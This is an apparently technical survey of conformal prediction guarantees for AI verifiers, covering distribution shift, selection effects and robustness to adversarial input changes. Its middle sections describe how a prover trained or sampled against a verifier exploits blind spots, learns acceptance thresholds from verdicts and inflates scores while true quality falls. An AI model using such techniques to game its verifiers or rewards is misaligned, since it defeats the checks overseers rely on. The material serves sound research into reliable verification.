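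The guarantee limits how often mistakes occur. The blind spot has little effect on that rate if the prover hits it once in 1,000 solutions, but a prover that searches for it could hit it every time.

### Averages over samples and cases

Conformal prediction's guarantee is an average over both calibration samples and new cases. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates derive how much set coverage varies from one calibration sample to another. With α at 10%, coverage averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for 99 graded cases and just under 1 point for 999. They point out that this result requires independence, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that a large sample is close to the distribution it came from.

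The average over new cases can hide large differences between groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of the others.

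The same can happen with a certified verifier. In the running example, 12 of the 612 accepted solutions are wrong, or about 2%. If all 12 are among 60 accepted geometry solutions, a student who receives a geometry solution has a 20% chance of getting a wrong one.

Even the overall figure is a probability only before anyone sees the data. Shafer and Vovk compare a 95% confidence level to an offer to bet at 19 to 1. The offer is fair beforehand, but someone who has seen the examples might want to withdraw it. For example, an empty prediction set cannot contain the true answer.

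### Why a guarantee for every input is out of reach

A user would prefer set coverage of at least 1 − α for each individual solution. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with showing that this is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the distribution.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove a version that applies to any set of labels, including a verifier's "correct" and "wrong". If exact inputs never repeat, and a method guarantees set coverage for each input under every possible distribution, then its set must contain each label with probability at least 1 − α at every input. A verifier that accepts only when the set is {correct} can therefore accept any given solution with probability at most α, because the set must include "wrong" the rest of the time. With α at 5%, it would have to decline to accept even an obviously correct solution at least 95%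 of the time.

For any solution x, the proof compares the real distribution with a second one that produces exactly x with the label "wrong" with a tiny probability ε, and otherwise matches the real one. Because the method must cover x under the second distribution too, its set at x must contain "wrong" with probability at least 1 − α. But the chance that any of the n calibration cases is one of these added cases is at most nε. If ε is small enough, the method nearly always receives the same data under both distributions, so its set at x must also contain "wrong" under the real one, with nearly the same probability.

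Written solutions are finite strings, so in principle they can repeat. The argument still holds approximately when each exact text has probability far below 1/n, as it does for long solutions.

A guarantee can hold for each input if we assume enough about the distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of the textbook prediction interval for linear regression, which is valid for every input if the relationship is linear and the noise is normal with constant variance. There is no comparably simple model of when a mathematical argument goes wrong.

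Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, that the prediction sets reach the target coverage in every group that makes up at least a given share of the population. A simple way to meet it is to multiply α by that share. For example, to allow at most 5% misses in any group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, one allows only 0.5% misses overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. Applying the same 5% limit to every group that makes up at least 0.1% of cases would require an overall α of 0.005%. Split conformal prediction would then need about 20,000 graded cases to avoid returning both labels every time.

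Guarantees for a few groups the user names in advance are much easier to obtain. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates compute a separate q for each group from its own calibration cases, and the rank argument then applies within each group. A verifier could have one threshold for algebra and another for geometry. The user has to grade enough cases in every group, and a kind of problem that the verifier judges badly won't have its own group if no one has thought of it.

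### Guarantees for selected cases

A user who acts only on accepted solutions wants a guarantee for those solutions. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) call this selection-conditional coverage. It requires a case's prediction set to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, given that the case has been selected.

Ordinary set coverage can fall far short of this. Jin and Ren cite a drug-discovery dataset where α was 1%, but more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" were wrong. Overall set coverage can still be 99% if such sets make up no more than about 3% of cases, by the same reasoning that gives the α/coverage bound for verifiers.

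Selection breaks exchangeability because the new case had to pass a filter and the calibration cases did not. Jin and Ren restore it by comparing the new case only with calibration cases that would have passed the same filter. Suppose a user has 100 new solutions and looks only at the ten with the highest scores. For each of these ten, the method puts each calibration case in its place and checks whether that case would have made the top ten. The calibration cases that pass this check form the reference set, and the rank argument applies within that set. If the selection rule also uses the calibration grades, the method builds a reference set for each possible label of the new solution.

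This works for any selection rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases. For a verifier with a fixed threshold, the reference set is the calibration solutions it accepts. A strict verifier accepts few of them, and if it accepts fewer than nine, the prediction set at α = 10% always contains both labels.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a second selection unless it is part of the rule from the start. For example, if the new sets for accepted solutions are sometimes {correct} and sometimes {correct, wrong}, a user who acts only on the {correct} sets is selecting again. The guarantee is still an average, now over the selected cases, so one kind of accepted solution can be wrong much more often than the rest.

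### Thresholds moved to new tasks

Leibniz already objected to Jacob Bernoulli's assumption of a stable distribution, because causes, and so probabilities, do not stay constant. Vovk reports this objection and credits Glenn Shafer with reminding him of it.

Balaji's test of thresholds set on GSM8K shows that a verifier can miss its error target when only the task changes. The new tasks were ARC-Challenge, two sets of commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA) and three logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The target was each model's error rate on GSM8K. The error rate among accepted answers usually exceeded the target on tasks where the overall error rate was above the target, and never did where the overall rate was below it. The largest excess was 28 percentage points.

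The results on the easier tasks are weak evidence that the thresholds work, because accepting every answer would have met the target there too. Across all 72 combinations of model, task and score, the error rate among accepted answers had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the new task's overall error rate. The thresholds helped less where the score was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. These results don't contradict the theorems, because GSM8K answers and answers to logic puzzles are not exchangeable.

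### Reweighting the calibration cases

A user who knows how the distribution has changed can restore the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) covers the case where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. It weights each calibration score by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the score's input in the new distribution divided by its probability in the old one.

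Suppose 80% of the calibration problems are algebra and 20% geometry, but later problems are half algebra and half geometry. An algebra case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a geometry case gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. In a sample of 100, the 80 algebra cases have a total weight of 50, and so do the 20 geometry cases. The method sets q so that enough of the total weight, rather than enough of the cases, lies at or below it.

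Stanton, Liu and colleagues, in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend this well beyond changes in the inputs. Given the collection of calibration cases and the new case, one can in principle calculate the probability that each is the new one and use those probabilities as weights. Exchangeability only makes the weights equal, and without it the user needs to know enough about the joint distribution to calculate them.

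Weighting also reduces the effective sample size of the calibration set, so set coverage varies more between calibration samples, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the algebra and geometry example, this gives about 64 for the 100 cases. If only one of the 100 had been a geometry problem, it would give about four.

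Weighting also requires that any kind of input that can occur in the new distribution was possible in the old one. *JAWS* (2022) states this overlap condition formally. If the calibration set could never have included geometry, no choice of weights can correct for its absence.

If the prover stays the same and only the mix of problems changes, the verifier's user can treat the problem as the input and estimate the ratio from ungraded problems. This fails if the prover changes, because the new prover may make different mistakes on the same problem. Treating the verifier's score as the input fails too, because a high score can mean different things for different provers, as Zhou and colleagues found in their tests.

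One could instead treat the full text of the problem and solution as the input. A consistent grader would always give the same text the same grade, so the condition on labels would hold. But the ratio would then be the new prover's probability of writing exactly that text divided by the old prover's. If the new prover gave each of 500 words a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the ratio would be 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 40 billion. With weights this extreme, a single calibration solution could determine q.

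### A penalty for unknown shifts

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) does not require the user to know the likelihood ratio. It bounds how much set coverage can be lost when the cases are not exchangeable. The user gives each calibration case a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. In the form given in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the bound is

set coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

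Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the original sequence and that of the sequence with calibration case i and the new case swapped. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the penalty disappears.

Suppose the prover's work drifts slowly, so that dᵢ is 0.1% for the most recent calibration case, 0.2% for the one before it, and so on. With 100 equally weighted cases, the penalty is 5 percentage points. If the weights instead shrink by 5% with each step back in time, the penalty falls to 1.8 points, but by the same rule of thumb the 100 cases count as only about 39 equally weighted ones.

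The user has to choose the weights without looking at the data. The distances are usually unknown, so in practice the user assumes that the shift is small. For a verifier, the penalty adds to the bound on joint error, and dividing the total by coverage gives the bound on selective error. With α at 10%, a penalty of 5 points and coverage of 61.2%, up to 24.5% of accepted solutions could be wrong.

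Neither method could have fixed the thresholds in Balaji's test. Reweighting fails because GSM8K contains no logic puzzles to reweight. The distances are close to 1 because school word problems are easy to tell from logic puzzles, so the penalty cancels the whole guarantee. The user has to grade solutions to the new task instead.

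## Why a prover that optimises against the verifier voids the guarantee

An adaptive prover's outputs depend on the verifier. The simplest kind, best-of-n, draws n solutions to a problem and submits the one the verifier scores highest. Others train on the verifier's scores or revise a solution until it passes. Even if the task stays the same, the solutions these provers submit are no longer exchangeable with the calibration solutions.

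The case against the guarantee has three premises:

1. The user set the threshold on graded solutions from the prover as it was before it adapted.
2. Optimisation shifts the prover's solutions towards high scores.
3. Some high-scoring solutions are wrong, because the verifier has blind spots.

If all three hold, selective error can rise while the certificate stays the same, because the certificate is calculated from old grades. Selective error doesn't have to rise, but the user no longer has a reason to believe the bound.

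The user partly controls whether the first premise holds. A developer could train a prover against the verifier, stop the training, and then calibrate on a fresh set of the prover's solutions that have been graded. The certificate would be valid for the finished prover, because the calibration solutions and the later ones come from the same source. If the prover keeps adapting, the user has to keep recalibrating.

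The second premise almost always holds for best-of-n. If the verifier accepts 60% of single solutions, there is a 97% chance that it accepts at least one of four independent draws. Training and revision are less certain to raise the score.

### Whether the top scores are reliable

The third premise depends on the verifier. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared two ways of choosing one solution from several draws. If the user picks at random among the solutions that pass the threshold, and all problems are alike, selective error stays the same however many draws there are. If the user picks the highest-scoring solution, selective error becomes the error rate at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average among solutions that pass.

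Iyengar found both outcomes with the same score, which combines many weak verifiers, on solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On MATH-500, picking the highest-scoring solution gave the right answer for 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each solution. On GPQA's science questions, it gave the right answer for only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% using a single judge's verdict.

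Selection also helps when the verifier's errors are random. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions from a model that was right 20.9% of the time. A perfect verifier picked a correct answer for 77.2% of the questions. With 10% of its verdicts flipped at random, it still picked a correct answer for 53.1%.

Even so, selective error went up. When this noisy verifier accepts a single answer, that answer is wrong about 30% of the time (0.791 × 0.1 wrong and accepted, against 0.209 × 0.9 correct and accepted). Of the selected answers, 47% were wrong, and the verifier had accepted nearly all of them. The questions differ in difficulty, and on one that the model almost never gets right, a few of the 32 wrong answers will pass by luck. A prover can therefore become much more accurate while its accepted answers become less reliable.

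### The best-of-n bound

Selection from a small number of draws can do only limited damage. Let J be the joint error for single solutions. The winner of best-of-n can be wrong and accepted only if at least one of the n draws is wrong and above the threshold. Each draw has probability J of this, so the probability that at least one does is at most n·J. Therefore

joint error of the winner ≤ n·J.

The draws don't have to be independent, but each must come from the same distribution as the calibration solutions. The bound then holds however the prover picks among them, even if the choice depends on which solutions are wrong. In a related result, Iyengar proves that when the choice among accepted solutions is random, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most n times the false-acceptance rate.

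Suppose the verifier has 60% coverage and 5% selective error, so J is 3%. Suppose also that the draws are independent and all problems are alike. The winner's selective error then depends on where the wrong solutions above the threshold lie in the score range.

| Draws | Bound on joint error | Selective error if wrong solutions score highest | If they are spread evenly | If they score just above the threshold |
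|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 6% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 12% | 11.8% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 24% | 21.6% | 5.0% | 0.05% |
| 32 | 96% | 62.3% | 5.0% | below 0.01% |

In the worst case, with 32 draws, the winner is wrong and accepted whenever at least one draw is wrong and accepted, which has probability 1 − 0.97³², or about 62%. The same certificate is compatible with all three orderings because it depends on how many mistakes are above the threshold, not how far above. When the calibration set contains only a few mistakes, their positions give little evidence about the ordering.

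Rare blind spots also matter more under selection. Suppose again that one in 1,000 solutions falls in a blind spot. If those solutions get the highest scores, they make up about 3% of best-of-32 winners, enough to exceed a 2% error target even if the verifier makes no other mistakes.

A user who knows the largest possible number of draws, n, can allow for it by dividing the target error by n. To keep joint error below 2% with 32 draws, the user has to certify a joint error below 0.0625% for single solutions. With one threshold and δ at 10%, this takes about 3,700 graded solutions with no accepted mistakes, compared with 114 for a prover that makes one draw.

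### Certificates under best-of-n

Balaji tested best-of-n against real certificates. Qwen3.5-4B wrote at least 32 usable solutions to each of 149 GSM8K problems, and Qwen3-4B did the same for 243. Balaji had not used any of these problems to fit the scores. Balaji set thresholds on single solutions to half of the problems and applied them to best-of-n winners on the other half. The target error rates, 16% and 10%, were the models' own error rates on earlier problems.

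The table gives the error rate among accepted winners as a multiple of the target, counting only the calibration samples that yielded a certificate.

| Model | Score based on | Samples with a certificate | 1 draw | 8 draws | 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Word probabilities | 3% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Internal activations | 14% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | Word probabilities | 9% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
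| Qwen3-4B | Internal activations | 5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |

In three of the four cases, the error rate rose from below the target to above it. The largest multiple, 1.52, corresponds to an error rate of about 15% instead of 10%. The exception was the classifier that reads Qwen3.5-4B's internal activations. Selecting on its score improved the solutions themselves, cutting the model's error rate from about 20% to 12%.

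These figures come from few problems and from the small share of samples that yielded a certificate, so they are better evidence that error can rise than of how much it rises. The error rate among accepted winners exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all calibration samples. This is within the 10% that δ allows, but only because most samples yielded no certificate.

Balaji then set the thresholds on best-of-n winners instead of single solutions. As in Jin and Ren's method, the calibration cases pass through the same selection as the new ones, so the guarantee holds again for every n. However, in most cases the guarantee covered almost nothing.

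| Model | Score based on | Coverage after recalibration, 1 draw | Coverage after recalibration, 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Word probabilities | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Internal activations | 8.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Word probabilities | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Internal activations | 2.6% | 0.0% |

This can happen in the worst case of the earlier example, where 62% of the winners are wrong and the wrong ones have the highest scores. Raising the threshold then removes right solutions first, so no threshold meets a 5% target and the correct result is to accept nothing.

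Recalibration also requires the user to reproduce the prover's selection on the calibration problems. The user cannot do this if the prover selects privately, and exchangeability breaks again if the prover moves from 8 draws to 32 after calibration.

### A learned verifier and one that runs the program

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compared two verifiers under much stronger selection. The prover drew short random programs, and a program's true quality was the share of eight input–output examples that it reproduced. One verifier ran the program on those examples. The other, a simple learned model, predicted the quality from how often each symbol and pair of symbols appeared in the program.

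The programs' average quality was 7.9% without selection, and 83.1% when the verifier that ran them picked from 2,048 draws. The learned verifier's picks were best at around 512 draws. Their quality fell to 10.4% at 2,048 draws, although their predicted quality kept rising.

The design guarantees the first of these results, because the executing verifier measures exactly what Reddy and Karmakar define as true quality and so can't be wrong. Real test suites, however, can be wrong. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a more thorough version. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. We can therefore learn something from Reddy and Karmakar's experiment about the learned verifier, which was deliberately crude, but little about verification by execution.

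The collapse also did not recur when Reddy and Karmakar repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with about ten billion possible programs and up to 4,096 draws. The quality of the simple verifier's picks levelled off at about 19%. A stronger learned verifier kept improving, to 35.7%, though it reached only 59% of the quality that execution achieved from the same draws.

Their theory helps explain why selection can keep helping. Suppose score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, both measured in standard deviations from their means. The expected quality of the highest-scoring draw is then ρ times its expected score. With ρ at 0.5 and 32 draws, its score averages about 2.07 and its quality about 1.03. Half of the apparent gain is illusory, but expected quality never falls as the number of draws increases. For it to fall, mistakes must be concentrated at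 high scores, as in a blind spot.

Reddy and Karmakar also tested language models as judges of Python programs, without letting them run the code. They divided the quality of the judge's pick by the quality of the best program available. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratio fell from 0.84 with two draws to 0.73 with 32. For the stronger Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, a change small enough to be due to chance.

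### Training and open-ended search

The best-of-n bound is useful because n is small and known. A training run can process thousands of outputs, and each update changes the distribution of the prover's next outputs. After the first update, the outputs no longer come from the distribution the user calibrated on, so multiplying the original joint error by the number of outputs does not give a valid bound. An open-ended search that modifies its own earlier outputs has the same problem.

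Information-theoretic bounds also show the difference. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that best-of-n shifts the distribution of outputs by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.5 for 32 draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the related Rényi divergences. The strictest of these is at most ln n, so no kind of output becomes more than n times as likely.

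Training methods often penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained prover and the original, but this is an average, so limiting it still allows a rare kind of output to become far more common. Suppose one in 1,000 of the original outputs falls in the verifier's blind spot. Best-of-32 sampling, which has a divergence of about 2.5 nats, can raise that share to at most about 3%, while a trained prover with the same divergence could raise it to about 46%. Ruling this out would require a different kind of limit, such as a bound on how far the prover can alter each input.

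In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training against a flawed verifier. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could calculate exactly which features of an input had determined the decision and grade each explanation from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.73 before training. The table shows the average grade after 150 training steps, using the mean of both runs where there were two.

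| Verifier used in training | True grade after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.87 |
| Language-model judge | 0.87 |
| Outdated copy of the access rules | 0.86 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.66 |
| Does not penalise irrelevant reasons | 0.65 |

The verifier in the last row illustrates the argument against the guarantee most clearly. In one run, it gave the trained model's explanations an average score of 0.94 while their true grade had fallen to 0.67. The second premise fails for the verifier that checked only the decision. It gave nearly every explanation full marks from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal.

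The outdated rules often gave the wrong score but rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher, and training on them did no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues found that errors in ranking, measured before training, predicted the damage better than the size of the verifier's scoring errors did. At the same level of ranking error, verifiers that scored above the true grade did more damage than those that scored below it.

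When they repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, failing to penalise irrelevant reasons did damage in all ten runs, and the damage was clear in seven. But the loss relative to exact training was at most 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not explain the difference. The good result for the language-model judge comes from a single run.

Reddy and Karmakar saw a larger fall when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, using the score from a frozen learned verifier as the reward. The average score rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the share of tests that the programs passed peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. Part of this fall may come from the training method, because the share also fell, from 0.69 to 0.46, for a model trained directly on the test results. Each condition had only one run.

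The training record can't always reveal such a failure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers two worlds in which the right outputs and the wrong outputs that exploit the verifier are swapped. Training starts from the same model in both worlds and the verifier gives the same scores, so the updates are also the same. A method that uses only this record therefore can't be guaranteed to suppress the wrong outputs and keep the right ones in both worlds. Telling the worlds apart requires new information, such as fresh grades, or an assumption that rules one of them out.

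Conformal guarantees for robots have the same weakness. Some robots use a failure detector whose alarm threshold is set by conformal calibration on earlier runs. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, conclude that the guarantee holds for a fixed control program but weakens for one trained against the detector, because exchangeability is lost. Nobody has yet measured how far a robot can exploit a learned verifier before the verifier's scores stop tracking the task.

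### Repeated submissions

A prover can benefit from repeated attempts even if it sees only whether each one passed. The verifier in the running example accepts 75% of right solutions and 6% of wrong ones. Suppose the prover solves half of the problems 80% of the time and the other half only 1% of the time. With one submission per problem, 10.5% of accepted solutions are wrong. If the prover can make up to 32 independent attempts at each problem and stops at the first acceptance, 43% are wrong.

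The prover in this example learns nothing from the verdicts and just gets more attempts at the hard problems, where nearly every accepted solution is wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern by re-grading accepted solutions to mathematics problems. Accepted solutions were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts before one passed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models the same situation with easy and hard tasks and an imperfect verifier.

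A prover can also learn the acceptance threshold from the verifier's verdicts. If it can estimate its own scores, it can halve the range of possible thresholds with each verdict, so ten verdicts narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. If the verifier's replies distinguish rejection from abstention, the prover can learn about the lower threshold too.

Knowing the threshold matters because the certificate covers an average over all accepted solutions, and those just above the threshold are often the riskiest. In the example used for Chow's rule, the riskiest 100 of 1,000 accepted solutions each had an 8% chance of being wrong. The verifier met its 2% target on the original mix, but a prover could raise the selective error to 8% by submitting only solutions like those, without finding a blind spot in the verifier.

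The user can limit the number of submissions, or calibrate on the whole process, so that each calibration case is a problem together with the first solution accepted in, say, five attempts. This calibration restores the guarantee if the prover makes its later attempts in the same way as during calibration. The guarantee fails if the prover uses what it learned from one problem on the next.

There is little direct evidence on how well language models exploit such feedback. Reddy and Karmakar had a model revise programs four times to raise a judge's score, showing it the score after each revision. The average score instead fell from 0.68 to 0.57, and true quality fell from 0.88 to 0.73. A few prompted revisions apply much less optimisation pressure than training, so this result doesn't show that the judge would remain reliable under stronger optimisation.

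### Provers without access to the verifier

One remedy is to give the prover no access to the verifier. If the prover's outputs don't depend on the verifier, an ordinary calibration set can represent them. Wan and colleagues make a similar distinction. A verifier needs only good average accuracy if it ranks candidates generated without access to its scores, but a verifier used as a training reward must have no region of wrong scores that training can find.

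Withholding access to the verifier removes the most direct form of optimisation, but different verifiers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If training against some other verifier led a prover to produce only wrong answers from that third, the average acceptance rate would be at least 75%, even though the prover never had access to any of the eight judges.

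The same overlap limits a check that Wan and colleagues propose, which is to score the prover before and after training with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers that the prover never trained against. If the panel's scores rise much less than the training verifier's, most of the apparent gain is probably spurious. But if the panel makes the same errors as the training verifier, its scores will rise too, and the check will miss the spurious gain.

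Access can also be indirect. If a developer trains the next version of the prover on solutions that the verifier accepted, the new version learns what passes without querying the verifier. Choosing between several versions of a prover by their acceptance rates has a similar effect, because it favours versions whose mistakes the verifier accepts. In both cases the user needs fresh grades for the version that will be used.

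## Conformal prediction that is robust to bounded changes in the input

New grades can restore a guarantee after a prover has adapted. Methods for image classifiers instead keep the old calibration set and assume that the adversary can alter each test image only slightly. The prediction sets allow for the worst alteration within that limit.

### The threat model

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) describes the usual set-up. The calibration cases are clean, and the test case starts out clean and exchangeable with them. An adversary then replaces the test input x with an altered input x̃ within distance r of x. The true label stays the same, and the predictor receives only x̃.

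For images, the distance is usually Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared changes in the colour values. The distances in these experiments are small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean change of 0.125 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph alters each value by about half a step on the usual 256-level scale. Even so, when Zargarbashi and Bojchevski attacked ordinary prediction sets on CIFAR-10, set coverage soon fell almost to zero as the allowed distance grew.

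A method has robust set coverage if

P(the set for x̃ contains the true label, for every x̃ within r of x) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability is over the calibration set and the clean test case. Because "for every" is inside the probability, the guarantee holds even against an adversary who looks at each case and chooses the most damaging change for it.

### Bounding the score

Here the score is high when a label fits well, the reverse of a nonconformity score. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps every label that scores at least q, a threshold set on the calibration cases. For each label, the robust version computes an upper bound on the score over all inputs within r of x̃, and keeps the label if this bound is at least q.

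The clean input x is within r of x̃, so the true label's bound is at least its score on x. The robust set for x̃ therefore contains the true label whenever the ordinary set for x does. The ordinary set contains it with probability at least 1 − α, so the robust set does too.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) also proves a guarantee for a version that computes, for each calibration case, a lower bound on the true label's score after any allowed change. This version sets q from these bounds, so new inputs need only their ordinary scores, but the user has to recalibrate to change r.

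A two-label verifier has a threshold q of 0.30 and scores a solution 0.78 for "correct" and 0.22 for "wrong". The ordinary set includes only labels that score at least q, so it is {correct} and the verifier accepts. If an allowed change can move a score by 0.10, "wrong" could have scored 0.32 on the clean solution. The robust set must therefore include both labels, and the verifier abstains. The robust verifier accepts only if "wrong" scores below 0.20.

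Joint error is now at most α, whatever allowed changes the adversary makes. The limit on selective error is still α divided by coverage, so it rises because the stricter rule reduces coverage. With α at 5%, a fall in coverage from 61.2% to 40% would raise the limit from 8.2% to 12.5%.

The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain the bound. Researchers usually compare them by the average number of labels in a set. If a method always returned both labels, a two-label verifier using it would never accept anything.

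### Averages over noisy copies

The first method, Randomized Smoothed Conformal Prediction (RSCP), appeared in 2021. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, explain that it replaces each score with its average over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. The noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so even a very erratic score must have similar averages on both. If a label's average score is p, then at any input within r its average is at most

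Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With r at 0.125 and σ at 0.25, an average of 0.22 could rise to 0.39.

This bound needs the exact average, which nobody can calculate for a neural network. RSCP estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and ignores the sampling error, so the proof doesn't cover the method people use in practice. The error is hard to correct because the threshold depends on every calibration score. Yan and colleagues calculate that if each of 10,000 estimates has a 99.9% chance of being within its margin, there is only about a 0.005% chance that all of them are.

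The repaired method, RSCP+, uses the estimate itself as the score. Each case gets its own independent noise, so the estimates are still exchangeable and the calibration scores need no correction. Relating the estimate for the clean test input to the estimate for the altered one still requires two margins for sampling error. Each margin is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of noisy copies and β is the probability that the margin is too small. The method also raises its coverage target by 2β.

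The margins greatly affect the two-label verifier. The table keeps the threshold at 0.30, r at 0.125 and σ at 0.25, with β at 0.1%.

| Allowance | The verifier accepts if "wrong" scores below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Altered inputs, exact averages | 0.15 |
| Altered inputs, 4,096 noisy copies | 0.10 |
| Altered inputs, 256 noisy copies | impossible |

With 256 copies, "wrong" would need a negative score, so the verifier would never accept. Yan and colleagues found the same on images, where RSCP+ with 256 copies and α at 10% returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

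Transforming the scores before averaging them produced useful sets. The transformation keeps the order of the scores but spreads them out near the threshold, so the same allowance lets in fewer labels. The average set size fell to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10, 26 on CIFAR-100 and, with a tighter formula for the sampling error, 59 on ImageNet.

### One certificate, or one noisy copy

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, counts the noisy copies on which a label scores at least some fixed value, rather than averaging the scores. It keeps the label if the share of such copies is large enough. Suppose the ordinary rule requires a share of 60%. With r at 0.25 and σ at 0.5, an allowed change can lower a share of 60% to 40% at worst, so the robust rule keeps every label with a share of at least 40%.

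This calculation depends only on the required share, r and σ, so the user does it once rather than for every case. The sampling error is also easier to bound, because the number of copies that pass is binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson limit applies. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies per image were enough for small sets. CAS, the best earlier smoothing method, returned much larger sets when it used fewer than 2,000 copies per image.

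Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number of copies to one. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration input and once to the new input, and then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target. The proof has three steps:

1. For a given clean case, let b be the probability, over the noise on the new input, that the set contains the true label. The average of b over cases is at least the stricter target.
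2. An allowed change can lower b to Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − r/σ) at worst.
3. This function is convex, so its average over cases is at least its value at the average b.

The user therefore picks a stricter target, so that 1 − α remains after the reduction in the second step. With α = 10%, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, this target is 96.3%.

Processing 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model took under three minutes. BinCP with 128 copies, which gives sets of similar size, took nearly six hours. However, the sets vary more from one draw of the noise to the next, and the guarantee holds only on average over fresh noise. An adversary who knows the noise in advance can break it. A prover that is allowed to resubmit the same solution gets a new draw each time, so it could keep trying until the solution passes.

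Zargarbashi and colleagues extend the method to conformal risk control, so it can bound a verifier's joint error directly. To keep joint error below 2% with the same r and σ, the user would calibrate to a target of about 0.53%. Conformal risk control would then need about 190 graded examples before it could accept any solutions, compared with 49 without an adversary.

### Bounds from the network itself

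Neural-network verification tools take a range of possible inputs and calculate, without using noise, the range of outputs that the network could produce. Exact calculation is very slow, so in practice the tools compute a wider range that is certain to contain every possible output. Jeary and colleagues use them to bound the scores in a method called VRCP, which supports several kinds of distance, whereas RSCP works only for Euclidean distance.

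Jeary and colleagues tested VRCP on fairly small networks. The prediction sets averaged 4.5 labels on CIFAR-10, 22.5 on CIFAR-100 and 72.5 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Calculating the bounds at calibration instead of at test time gave slightly larger sets. The bounds took 0.5 seconds per image to calculate on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with about 0.09 seconds for smoothed scores. For large networks, they expect exact methods to take too long and faster ones to give bounds too loose to be useful.

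The guarantee required much larger sets, although the attack tested did little damage. At these distances (0.02 to 0.03), ordinary sets still contained the true label in 88% to 89% of attacked cases, against a target of 90%. The robust sets contained it in 96% to 99% but were about two to three times as large. A stronger attack might have lowered the ordinary sets' coverage further.

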